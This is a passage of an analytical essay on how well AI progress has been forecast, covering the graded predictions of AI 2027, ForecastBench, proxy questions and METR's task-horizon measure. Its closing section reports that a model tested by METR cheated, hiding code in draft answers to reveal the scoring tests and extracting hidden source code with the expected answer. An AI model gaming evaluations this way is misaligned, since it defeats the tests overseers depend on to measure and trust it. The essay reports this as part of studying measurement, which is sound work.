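| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The graders scored each quantitative prediction by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario allows two months for a change and it takes four, the pace is 50%. Their overall figure, an average over categories of prediction, was about 65%, so progress had been roughly a third slower than in the scenario. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of those were about computing power, and the graders thought this gave that subject too much weight.

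Some of the individual grades are also open to argument. Progress on task horizons was 66% as fast as the group's published curve predicted, but that curve contained an error, and progress was slightly ahead of the corrected version. The scenario scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the group has since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. According to a reply from the AI 2027 side on the blog Second Thoughts, the grade compares a best guess for February 2026 with the original estimate from April 2025. Because both figures are estimates, the low grade is weak evidence that progress was slow.

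By August 2026, events had caught up somewhat with the scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Todd adds that the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's actual annualised revenue was about $65 billion.

AI 2027 chose 2027 because it seemed the single most likely year, but it held that delays could be much longer than any acceleration. Its medians were therefore later, and they implied a pace somewhat below 100% of the scenario's. A pace below 100% does count against readers who took the story as an average forecast.

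### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that almost everyone has underestimated AI. In his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts were somewhat closer, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Results for benchmark scores and revenue since 2022 mostly support him, though the size and sometimes the direction of the error depended on who was forecasting. The tournament's superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. The AI Digest's readers were close on most benchmarks, but both they and the AI 2027 group overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

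Metaculus users have moved their forecasts for general AI both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecasts went from about 50 years away to about five. More recently, the date for "weakly general AI", the easier of the site's two best-known questions, has moved later. As of July 2026, it was August 2028. That question requires a single AI to pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to judges. A forecaster could therefore move the date later because she doubts that anyone will soon test one system on all of these tasks, even if she thinks AI is improving faster than she expected.

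Forecasts that something will definitely happen also tend to overestimate change, since they can be wrong only if the event does not happen. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of the predictions it made for the year ahead between 2018 and 2025. It rated 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. The report picks predictions that are interesting to read, so its record may reflect a preference for bold claims more than how people forecast AI in general.

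Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low mainly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%. On a steady trend, it is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Together, these mistakes would make forecasts too low on nearly every benchmark, so a long list of underestimates may reflect only one or two separate errors.

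Forecasters who assumed that recent trends would continue have done best on the whole. Participants in the tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, and extending the trend did at least as well as their combined judgment. This supports the view that capabilities keep growing at the recent rate, though the evidence covers periods of one to four years and mostly numerical questions. Forecasts that assumed hard things are always ten years away, or that the acceleration of 2024 would fade, did worse over the same period. Extending the trend failed for revenue, where growth sped up.

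None of this shows that AI is easier or harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule both overall and on the AI questions, where their advantage was only about 70% as large. That may be because those 56 questions happened to be harder.

### The same people's views of the distant future

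The superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result also gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Whether the second estimate is also too low depends on how the two beliefs are connected. One superforecaster might have given fast progress a 10% chance, and put the risk of extinction at 2% if progress was fast and 0.2% if it was slow, which gives 0.38% overall. Once she sees that progress is fast, she should raise her estimate to 2%, about five times her original figure. Another might think the risk is 0.38% however quickly AI improves, because she expects people to keep control of it either way. She has made the same mistake about mathematics but has no reason to change her estimate of extinction. Readers can't tell these two forecasters apart from their scores, but might be able to from their written reasons.

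In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that people can also agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects human-level AI to take decades, differ in this important way, with Erdil thinking that benchmarks reveal less about progress towards human-level AI. Both could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

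Similarly, the graded 2025 predictions in AI 2027 don't test its most important claim, that automated research will lead to superintelligence within about a year, because they cover the period before that process starts. The AI Futures Project stretched the scenario to match the measured pace and got a range of late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the untested part will be wrong by the same proportion as the tested part.

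The group still has no settled forecast of when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it to mid-2028, partly because AI was improving at coding faster than they had expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, though Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take until October 2070 or later. Both forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The two men work together and have seen the same results, but their medians are still more than two years apart.

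AI researchers have changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe without any outcome to learn from. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey to 10% a year later. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of respondents change their answers. The 2024 average was 18%, much higher than the median, because some respondents gave very high figures.

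Forecasts of actual harm have hardly been tested. AI 2027 predicted that in 2025 no chatbot would behave as alarmingly as some had in 2023 and 2024 unless a user deliberately provoked it. Then Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself MechaHitler. The AI Futures Project could not decide whether this counted, because users had prompted only some of the behaviour. When a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post for the expert panel, raised the subject of risk, the panel's organisers replied that they would include some risk questions in future rounds. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from, and recommends collecting more.

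## Why attention goes to what can be measured

"Will Congress do a good job?" doesn't work as a forecasting contest question, because people will still disagree about the answer when the year is over. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, written for a 2026 contest, suggests asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December, and preferably naming the *New York Times* tracker that will supply the figure. Anyone could settle that version quickly, but it is about public opinion, and Congress might lose approval by doing something necessary and unpopular.

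Questions about AI change in the same way. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives one example of a question that is hard to pin down: whether AI companies' safety measures are "competent". An author who starts with that question will probably end up asking a different one.

### From a target to a proxy

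People will dispute what "competent" means, so the author instead asks whether the leading AI companies will have a written safety policy. *Systematizing Epistemics* draws a parallel with police officers who don't want to defend their judgment in court. They prefer enforcing a speed limit to enforcing a ban on "unsafe" driving, because the speed limit is a clear rule. The new question still needs a definition of "leading". Sempere's group counts any company that, in the last two years, has trained a model using at least 1% as much computation as the largest training run up to then. This definition works only while somebody keeps good records of training runs.

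She also needs an answer soon, because the organisers can't award prizes and the forecasters can't learn from their mistakes until they have it. She sets a deadline of 31 December. A distant deadline would also leave more time for something to make the question impossible to resolve. In an example from *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, the answer depends on the reports of a news outlet that later closes. Forecasting platforms often cancel such questions, which wastes the work people put into them. Cancellations are common even in short contests. In the tournament covered by Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers annulled 30 of 327 questions.

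One question writer relies on what companies publish on their websites, because anyone should be able to look up the answer. Question writers who want numbers usually have to use figures that somebody already collects. Metaculus' tournament on AI progress opened with questions about the number of language-processing papers posted to a preprint site, software's share of American GDP, and the price of graphics chips. Sempere thinks such questions add to a general understanding of the field but have little connection to anyone's decisions.

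The question writer also wants people to answer her question. If nearly every leading company already has a safety policy, asking whether companies have one is too easy to be interesting, so she asks how many will publish a new version. The contest offers its ten best question writers between $150 and $700 each. According to Sempere, most platforms pay forecasters badly or not at all, and Metaculus' scoring rule encouraged them to answer many questions, so they spend little time on each. Few of them will answer a question that takes a month of reading.

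The question is now "How many leading AI companies will publish a new version of their safety policy by 31 December?" Each change made the question easier to settle, but together the changes removed the part about competence, so a company could add to the total by publishing a weaker policy.

People can disagree about how to measure even quantities that look precise. Sempere's example is the amount of computation a dollar buys. The AI company Inflection raised money from Nvidia and Microsoft and paid it back to them for chips and data centres, so it is unclear what the chips actually cost. Forecasters also have to agree on how precise each calculation must be, and on whether multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as one operation or two. The share of work that machines have automated is even harder to measure, because a company might never automate an ordinary restaurant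 but might design a new kind, with a menu that suits machines. Similarly, portable music players let people hear music without automating concert halls.

Some forecasters predict what matters to them even when they won't be able to score the forecast. Staff at Open Philanthropy forecast the results of grants, and most of those forecasts are imprecise because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible, or far too expensive, to state precisely. As a result, nobody can say later how accurate many of these forecasts were. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* describes how research on accuracy across the field is effectively limited to clearly stated forecasts, although most real-world forecasts are not clear. So nearly everything researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions that somebody had already made easy to settle.

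### Questions that software can write

Software can generate forecasting questions from a public data series without a person writing each one. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing test of AI forecasters that uses both data-series questions and event questions. Software writes the data-series questions by filling in a template, for example to ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. The event questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have asked, for example, whether a Democrat will win the 2028 presidential election. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) treats the event questions as a test of judgmental forecasting and the data-series questions as a test of extending a time series.

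Data-series questions are much easier to produce than event questions. ForecastBench's original bank held 4,375 data-series questions and 2,060 event questions, and half of the bank came from a single database of political conflict. The organisers now correct for the imbalance by releasing 250 questions of each kind every two weeks. They also average the two kinds separately, so that the more numerous forecasts on data series don't dominate the overall score.

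The mix of questions matters because it can change who wins. These are Brier scores from 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best AI model in the comparison with people:

| Forecaster | Data-series questions | Event questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The public and the AI model were almost level on average, but the model was better at forecasting data series and worse at forecasting events. Superforecasters were more accurate than either on both types of question.

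AI systems have since caught up, first on data series. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on data-series questions in May 2026, and by July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on event questions. The institute, which runs the test, thinks data-series questions may favour AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. Event questions more often need judgment about something new.

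Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in people remaining better than machines, disputed the result. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the company objected that all the superforecasters' answers dated from July 2024, and that one AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. The company's complaint about the age of the human forecasts is fair despite its commercial interest, and the institute had listed the same problem among its own caveats.

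Dominus found that forecasters can do fairly well on the event questions by copying the market's price. They are shown the price from ten days before their answers are due. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, ForecastBench's own test models typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and copying the price would score 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest. For half of the event questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

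So even on most questions meant to test judgment, a crowd has already done much of the judging. A forecaster who does well on them may have little to offer on a question with no market, such as whether AI companies' safety measures are competent.

### One search under the lamp

The man looking for his keys under the streetlight may be right to start there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the keys are under the streetlight, where one search would find them 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that they are in the dark park, where one search would find them 5% of the time. A search under the streetlight succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a search in the park with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If both searches take the same effort, he should try the streetlight first, even though the keys are probably in the park.

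After one failed search, the chance that the keys are under the lamp falls from 10% to about 1.1%, so a second search there has about a 1% chance of success, compared with about 5% for a search of the park. He should move to the park unless searching under the lamp again would take less than a fifth of the effort. If each search takes the same effort, he should search the park 32 times before going back to the lamp.

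| Plan for ten searches | Chance of finding the keys |
|---|---|
| All under the lamp | 10% |
| All in the park | 36% |
| One under the lamp, then nine in the park | 42% |

A torch would also help. If it doubled his chance of finding the keys in the dark to 10%, the park would be as good a place to start as the lamp. Similarly, anything that makes a forecaster's judgment about the target more accurate is worth the effort, even if that judgment never becomes as reliable as measurement.

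A man searching for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there at least knows that he hasn't found them. A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score learns the result on the due date and gets a Brier score, but he can't tell from either whether he has learned anything about what the benchmark is meant to indicate. His forecasts could improve for years without his noticing that he should be forecasting something else.

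### A perfect forecast of the wrong thing

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many jobs AI will eliminate in each of several countries, and can predict perfectly what share of firms in each country will use AI. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means an exact positive one, then even his perfect forecast of AI use explains only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in job losses across countries.

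A colleague ignores the proxy and makes a rough judgment about job losses directly. Her estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, so they explain 25% of the variation and leave 75% unexplained. If the proxy and her judgment are independent given the target, the best combination of the two forecasts leaves about 70% unexplained.

| Forecast | Variation left unexplained | Reduction in typical error |
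|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast of the proxy | 91% | 5% |
| Rough judgment of the target | 75% | 13% |
| Both, if independent given the target | 70% | 16% |

The best combination gives her judgment about twice the weight of his proxy. His forecast helps because he has information she lacks, but it would help less if she had already used that information. If she had relied on the share of firms using AI so heavily that her estimates had a correlation of 0.6 with it, combining the two forecasts would be no better than using hers alone.

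Forecasters can also easily spend effort in the wrong place. Suppose his forecast of the proxy had a correlation of only 0.9 with the proxy's actual value, and gave him no other information about job losses. Making that forecast perfect would cut the unexplained share of the variation in job losses from about 93% to 91%. If she could raise the correlation of her judgment with job losses from 0.5 to 0.6, the unexplained share would fall from 75% to 64%. But his improvement would show up in his scores within a year, while hers might not show up for decades.

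All these correlations are invented. Estimating them would require a record of the target, and a forecaster who had one would depend less on proxies. A short record would not help much. With 20 past cases, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one from about −0.16 to 0.66, and an observed 0.5 with one from about 0.07 to 0.77, so 20 cases would be too few to tell whether the proxy or the judgment was better. With no past cases, someone who prefers the proxy because it is objective is still making a judgment about how it relates to the target, as is someone who rejects it.

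### The case for the lamp

One advantage of measurement over judgment is that its results accumulate. *Concrete AI Timelines*, a blog post, criticizes most questions about AI progress, like "When will we have AGI?", as long-term, vague and very general. It proposes many narrower questions with clear metrics and set dates, between three months and ten years away. A forecaster who answers a hundred of these will soon have a record that other people can examine, unlike someone who only discusses AGI, and that record may be some evidence about her longer forecasts.

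Measured questions also expose mistakes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran a forecasting project called Foretell with volunteers who were mainly graduate students. In CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, two of the volunteers' biggest misses were about the US Defense Department's spending on AI. They expected it to rise well above its trend, but it fell below. They also expected funding for facial recognition companies, and media controversy about the technology, to continue on trend, but both declined. If the volunteers had instead been asked whether the department would "take AI seriously" or facial recognition would "remain important", they could easily have told themselves afterwards that they had been right.

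Vague predictions make that sort of self-deception easy. Sempere quotes a review of futurists by Dan Luu, who found that the poor predictors rarely examined their past errors. They picked a few old predictions that had come true, or that sounded similar to something that had happened, and used them to promote the next batch. Sempere makes a related complaint about some people who expect AI to kill everyone. If they think AI will seem harmless until it turns on humanity, and have no firm views about what will happen before then, nobody can show that they are wrong in time for it to matter.

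These are good reasons to keep measuring, but results accumulate only for things somebody thought to measure. Sempere suspects that with AI, nobody has considered the right hypothesis in many cases. Most observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the dangers of AI for years, failed to predict the rise of large language models. He still thinks it would be a mistake to give up forecasting for something like scenario planning, which may assume even more about how events will unfold.

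### Many indicators for one broad question

Forecasters can address a broad question by asking several measurable questions related to it. Tetlock and two colleagues acknowledged that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". Tetlock proposed asking clusters of short-range questions that can be scored individually and together inform a larger debate. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) tried a simplified version for CSET in *Future Indices*.

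They started with three scenarios for 2025. In one, tension between the United States and China rose while the AI industry grew. In another, tension rose while the industry declined and came to rely on defence money. In the third, tension fell, the industry grew, and much of its workforce became remote and global. They listed trends that would come before each scenario and chose metrics for each trend. For rising tension, they used trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

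Volunteers then forecast each metric, and Page and his colleagues compared the results with a projection from historical data. They divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% range, so that a small departure from a steady trend would count as much as a large departure from an erratic one. For trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with a range $151 billion wide. The volunteers forecast $510 billion, a departure of −0.8. The actual figure was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5, so the volunteers' error was 0.3.

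On the first 16 metrics to resolve, the volunteers' average error was 0.34, against about 0.55 for the projections. The volunteers were more accurate on eight metrics, less accurate on three and about equally accurate on five. CSET advises caution because the sample was small and some forecasters may have seen data from the period they were forecasting. The scores also measure only how well the volunteers predicted the indicators, not whether the indicators track tension between the two countries.

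Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give each indicator. The four metrics for tension had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average about 0.6. Page and colleagues point out that giving half the weight to trade and a tenth to the flights raises the average to 0.8. Swapping those two weights would lower it to 0.4.

The problem gets worse when the indicators feed into whole scenarios. The volunteers expected a huge increase in remote jobs for software engineers, with a departure of 5.2, and no other trend was above 0.6. A simple average of the trends, each counted as positive if it points towards the scenario and negative if it points away, gives very different results with and without remote work:

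| Scenario | With remote work | Without remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Tension rises, AI industry grows | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tension rises, AI industry declines | −0.86 | 0.23 |
| Tension falls, AI industry grows | 0.86 | −0.23 |

Page and colleagues judged the two scenarios with rising tension to be the most likely, which matches the last column. One indicator is enough to put the remaining scenario first. They decided not to calculate an overall score for each scenario because, with so few metrics, a score would magnify errors without adding insight.

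People can also agree on an indicator but disagree about what it means. In a second trial, CSET asked 17 experts and policymakers about the future of the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. Some of their disagreement came from different forecasts. For example, the optimists predicted higher revenue for large technology companies than the pessimists did, and the crowd of nearly 400 forecasters sided with the pessimists. But revenue figures could not settle whether a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, which nearly half of the optimists and none of the pessimists believed.

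In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the questions that would most change the minds of people worried about AI were mainly about research into making AI systems behave as intended. Sceptics would learn more from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Indicators chosen by only one side could therefore leave out most of what would persuade the other.

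Conditional forecasts are a better way to choose indicators. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 3%. She sees a 10% chance of a result that would raise her estimate to 12%, and without that result she would lower it to 2%. It is worth asking whether that result will occur. A question that could only move her estimate to 2.9% or 3.1% is hardly worth her time, however many people are discussing it.

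McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed experts to find informative questions about AI risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the results with the AI questions that had attracted the most activity on two forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters estimated that the average expert-derived question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the platform questions about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. This is some evidence that attention goes to the wrong questions. But eight people is a small group, and the measure is how much they expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should.

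Sempere admires CSET's approach but points out that it multiplies the work of writing questions, that very similar questions can be dull to forecast, and that a concept like "disempowering humanity" stays ambiguous no matter how many indicators are used for it. The institute's project took about a year and a half. Foretell, the pilot that CSET hoped to scale up, became part of a larger forecasting programme for the US government in January 2022.

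### Asking judges to decide

An author can keep the original question if she names people who will decide the answer later. In the method Open Philanthropy describes, she writes down the vague forecast, perhaps with her reasons and some examples of what would count, and appoints a judge or a panel. Forecasters then predict the verdict. For example, she could ask whether three named experts will agree in December that the leading AI companies' safety measures are competent, so that she doesn't have to measure competence by counting documents.

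Metaculus used named judges for a question about "low-energy nuclear reactions", a supposed source of energy that most physicists don't believe in. The question was whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its device generated substantial excess heat. Huw Price and Carl Shulman would decide, and if they disagreed, a panel of three physicists would vote. The question didn't define "convincing", but forecasters knew in advance who would judge the evidence.

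When a panel judges the outcome, the forecast is partly about the judges. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that companies' safety measures will be competent. She expects the panel to say yes 90% of the time if the measures are competent and 20% of the time if they aren't, perhaps because companies are good at presenting themselves. Her forecast of a yes verdict is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. A reader who takes that as her view of the companies will think she is more optimistic than she is. He could work back to 30% if he knew how often she expected the panel to be wrong in each case, but forecasters seldom state this.

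More judges would help if their mistakes were independent. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time would then reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. If all three rely on the same company reports, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the majority may be hardly better than one judge. Judges may also refuse to rule or be unavailable, and a distant deadline makes both more likely.

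Cost is probably the main reason panels are uncommon. Open Philanthropy calls the method often prohibitively expensive, and a serious panel has to read the evidence on every question, whereas ForecastBench's software can resolve hundreds of data-series questions overnight. An organiser with a fixed budget can therefore get either a few verdicts on the questions she cares about or a very large number of results on things that are already measured. Only the second option will give her forecasters a track record soon.

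Panels also can't help with questions that resolve too late, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. Sempere mentions a method related to reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what another group will believe a year later, but this adds another step between the forecast and the event. A panel could, however, rule each year on whether people were losing control of AI systems, if its members could still recognise the signs and were free to report them.

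## What AI benchmarks and task horizons leave out

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. The chart shows each leading model's task horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Forecasters now rely on it heavily. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

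### From timed tasks to a forecast

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, because one very slow time distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. METR also runs the AI model six times on each task, using software that lets the model use tools. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

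Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success:

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 73 seconds | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
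| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

These figures are invented, but they show why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar. A company that needed correct work 99% of the time could give this model only tasks of about a minute. METR says that 80% horizons have followed a very similar trend to 50% horizons, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

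Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend. METR (2026) reported three doubling times in January, depending on where the trend starts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and a working month of 167 hours is about five doublings longer, so the forecast for month-long tasks depends heavily on the starting year:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Wait from 320 minutes to a working month |
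|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years |

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people matter less for the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating those times as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 would shift the forecast date by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

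### What kinds of work the tasks lack

METR's January set contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, METR can't measure the strongest models precisely. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour task horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

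The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences from real tasks: none involves other autonomous agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Lee says that in a real workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goals may change, and people may disagree about whether somebody did the job well.

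How long a task takes a person depends on how much they already know about the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. On some real problems from METR's own code, contractors took much longer than the staff who maintained the code. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than two hours.

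METR's researchers tried to measure this untidiness by checking their longer tasks for 16 features of messy work, such as a novel situation or real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone predicted, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Time horizons there followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

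In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, though, the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

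### Whether hours measure difficulty

Some critics doubt that human time is a sensible unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon spent about five years on information theory and Roald Amundsen about three on sailing the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. A task can be hard because it needs a lot of digging or arithmetic, a talent for persuasion, or a new idea, and a model might improve at one of these without improving at the others.

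The critics' stronger argument is that automatically scored benchmarks can only include tasks whose author knows in advance exactly what counts as a solution. Many of the problems people care about most, such as finding a better way to build AI, are hard partly because nobody yet knows what would count as one. A clear test of success also gives developers something to train a model on, so models tend to be unusually good at the tasks that are easiest to measure. If so, benchmarks overstate what AI can do elsewhere, and progress on simple coding tasks may be a poor guide to when AI could do original research or overpower humanity.

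Defenders reply that the trend doesn't need a theory behind it, since AI researchers have long relied on the observation that larger training runs make models more capable fairly predictably, without a deep explanation of why. But how far an observed trend can be trusted depends on the range of cases behind it, and METR's own scale rates even its messiest tasks as less messy than writing a research paper. Similar trends on messier tasks and in other fields are some evidence that the pattern extends further. They are stronger evidence that AI will get better at messy work than of when it will reach a given standard.

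Another reply is that coding, unlike most proxies, helps to bring about what it is used to forecast. A model that can complete longer coding tasks lets AI companies run more experiments, which could speed up AI research even if the model never has an original idea. This seems partly right, since much of the work of setting up an experiment is routine. But the gain would be small if researchers were already short of computing power, or if choosing the right experiment were the hard part.

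Statisticians can at least check how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI within METR's own tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for early versions of GPT-4, so a trend that starts there includes this easier range and may make later progress look less impressive than it was.

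Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this kind of problem affects every measure of AI capability. No unit of AI capability stays the same size across its scale, as a degree Celsius does. Claims that progress is exponential, or that it has hit a wall, may therefore partly reflect the scale used. Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting when AI will do something specific, such as run a research project unaided, but they then need a way to connect that achievement to the scale.

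Some researchers propose recording several features of each task instead of length alone. A useful feature would be measurable before any AI could do the task, be easy to interpret, show a steady trend, and explain most of what makes the task hard. Human time does well on the first three criteria, but METR's results on messy tasks show that it doesn't explain enough of the difficulty. Price seems to have the same problem. On a benchmark made from freelance programming jobs, pay was not closely related to how hard a job was for AI. Candidate features include the cost of labour, the time a similar job takes in practice, the value of the result, and how much help a person gives an AI when they do the task together.

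The most promising alternative measure of task difficulty may be the combined cost of human and AI labour. METR could then study people as they now work, with AI tools, and include projects that several people share. But AI labour gets cheaper every year, so the same task would appear to get easier. A forecast based on many task features would be harder to check by common sense, because most people can picture a two-hour task but not a task described by eight numbers.

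### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the answer depended on the model's conduct. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

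| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about 4.6 doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, the choice of rule makes as much difference as 20 months of progress.

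None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense to a customer who wants honest work, but it assumes the model couldn't have done the task properly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a skill the task wasn't meant to test. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Instead, it judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

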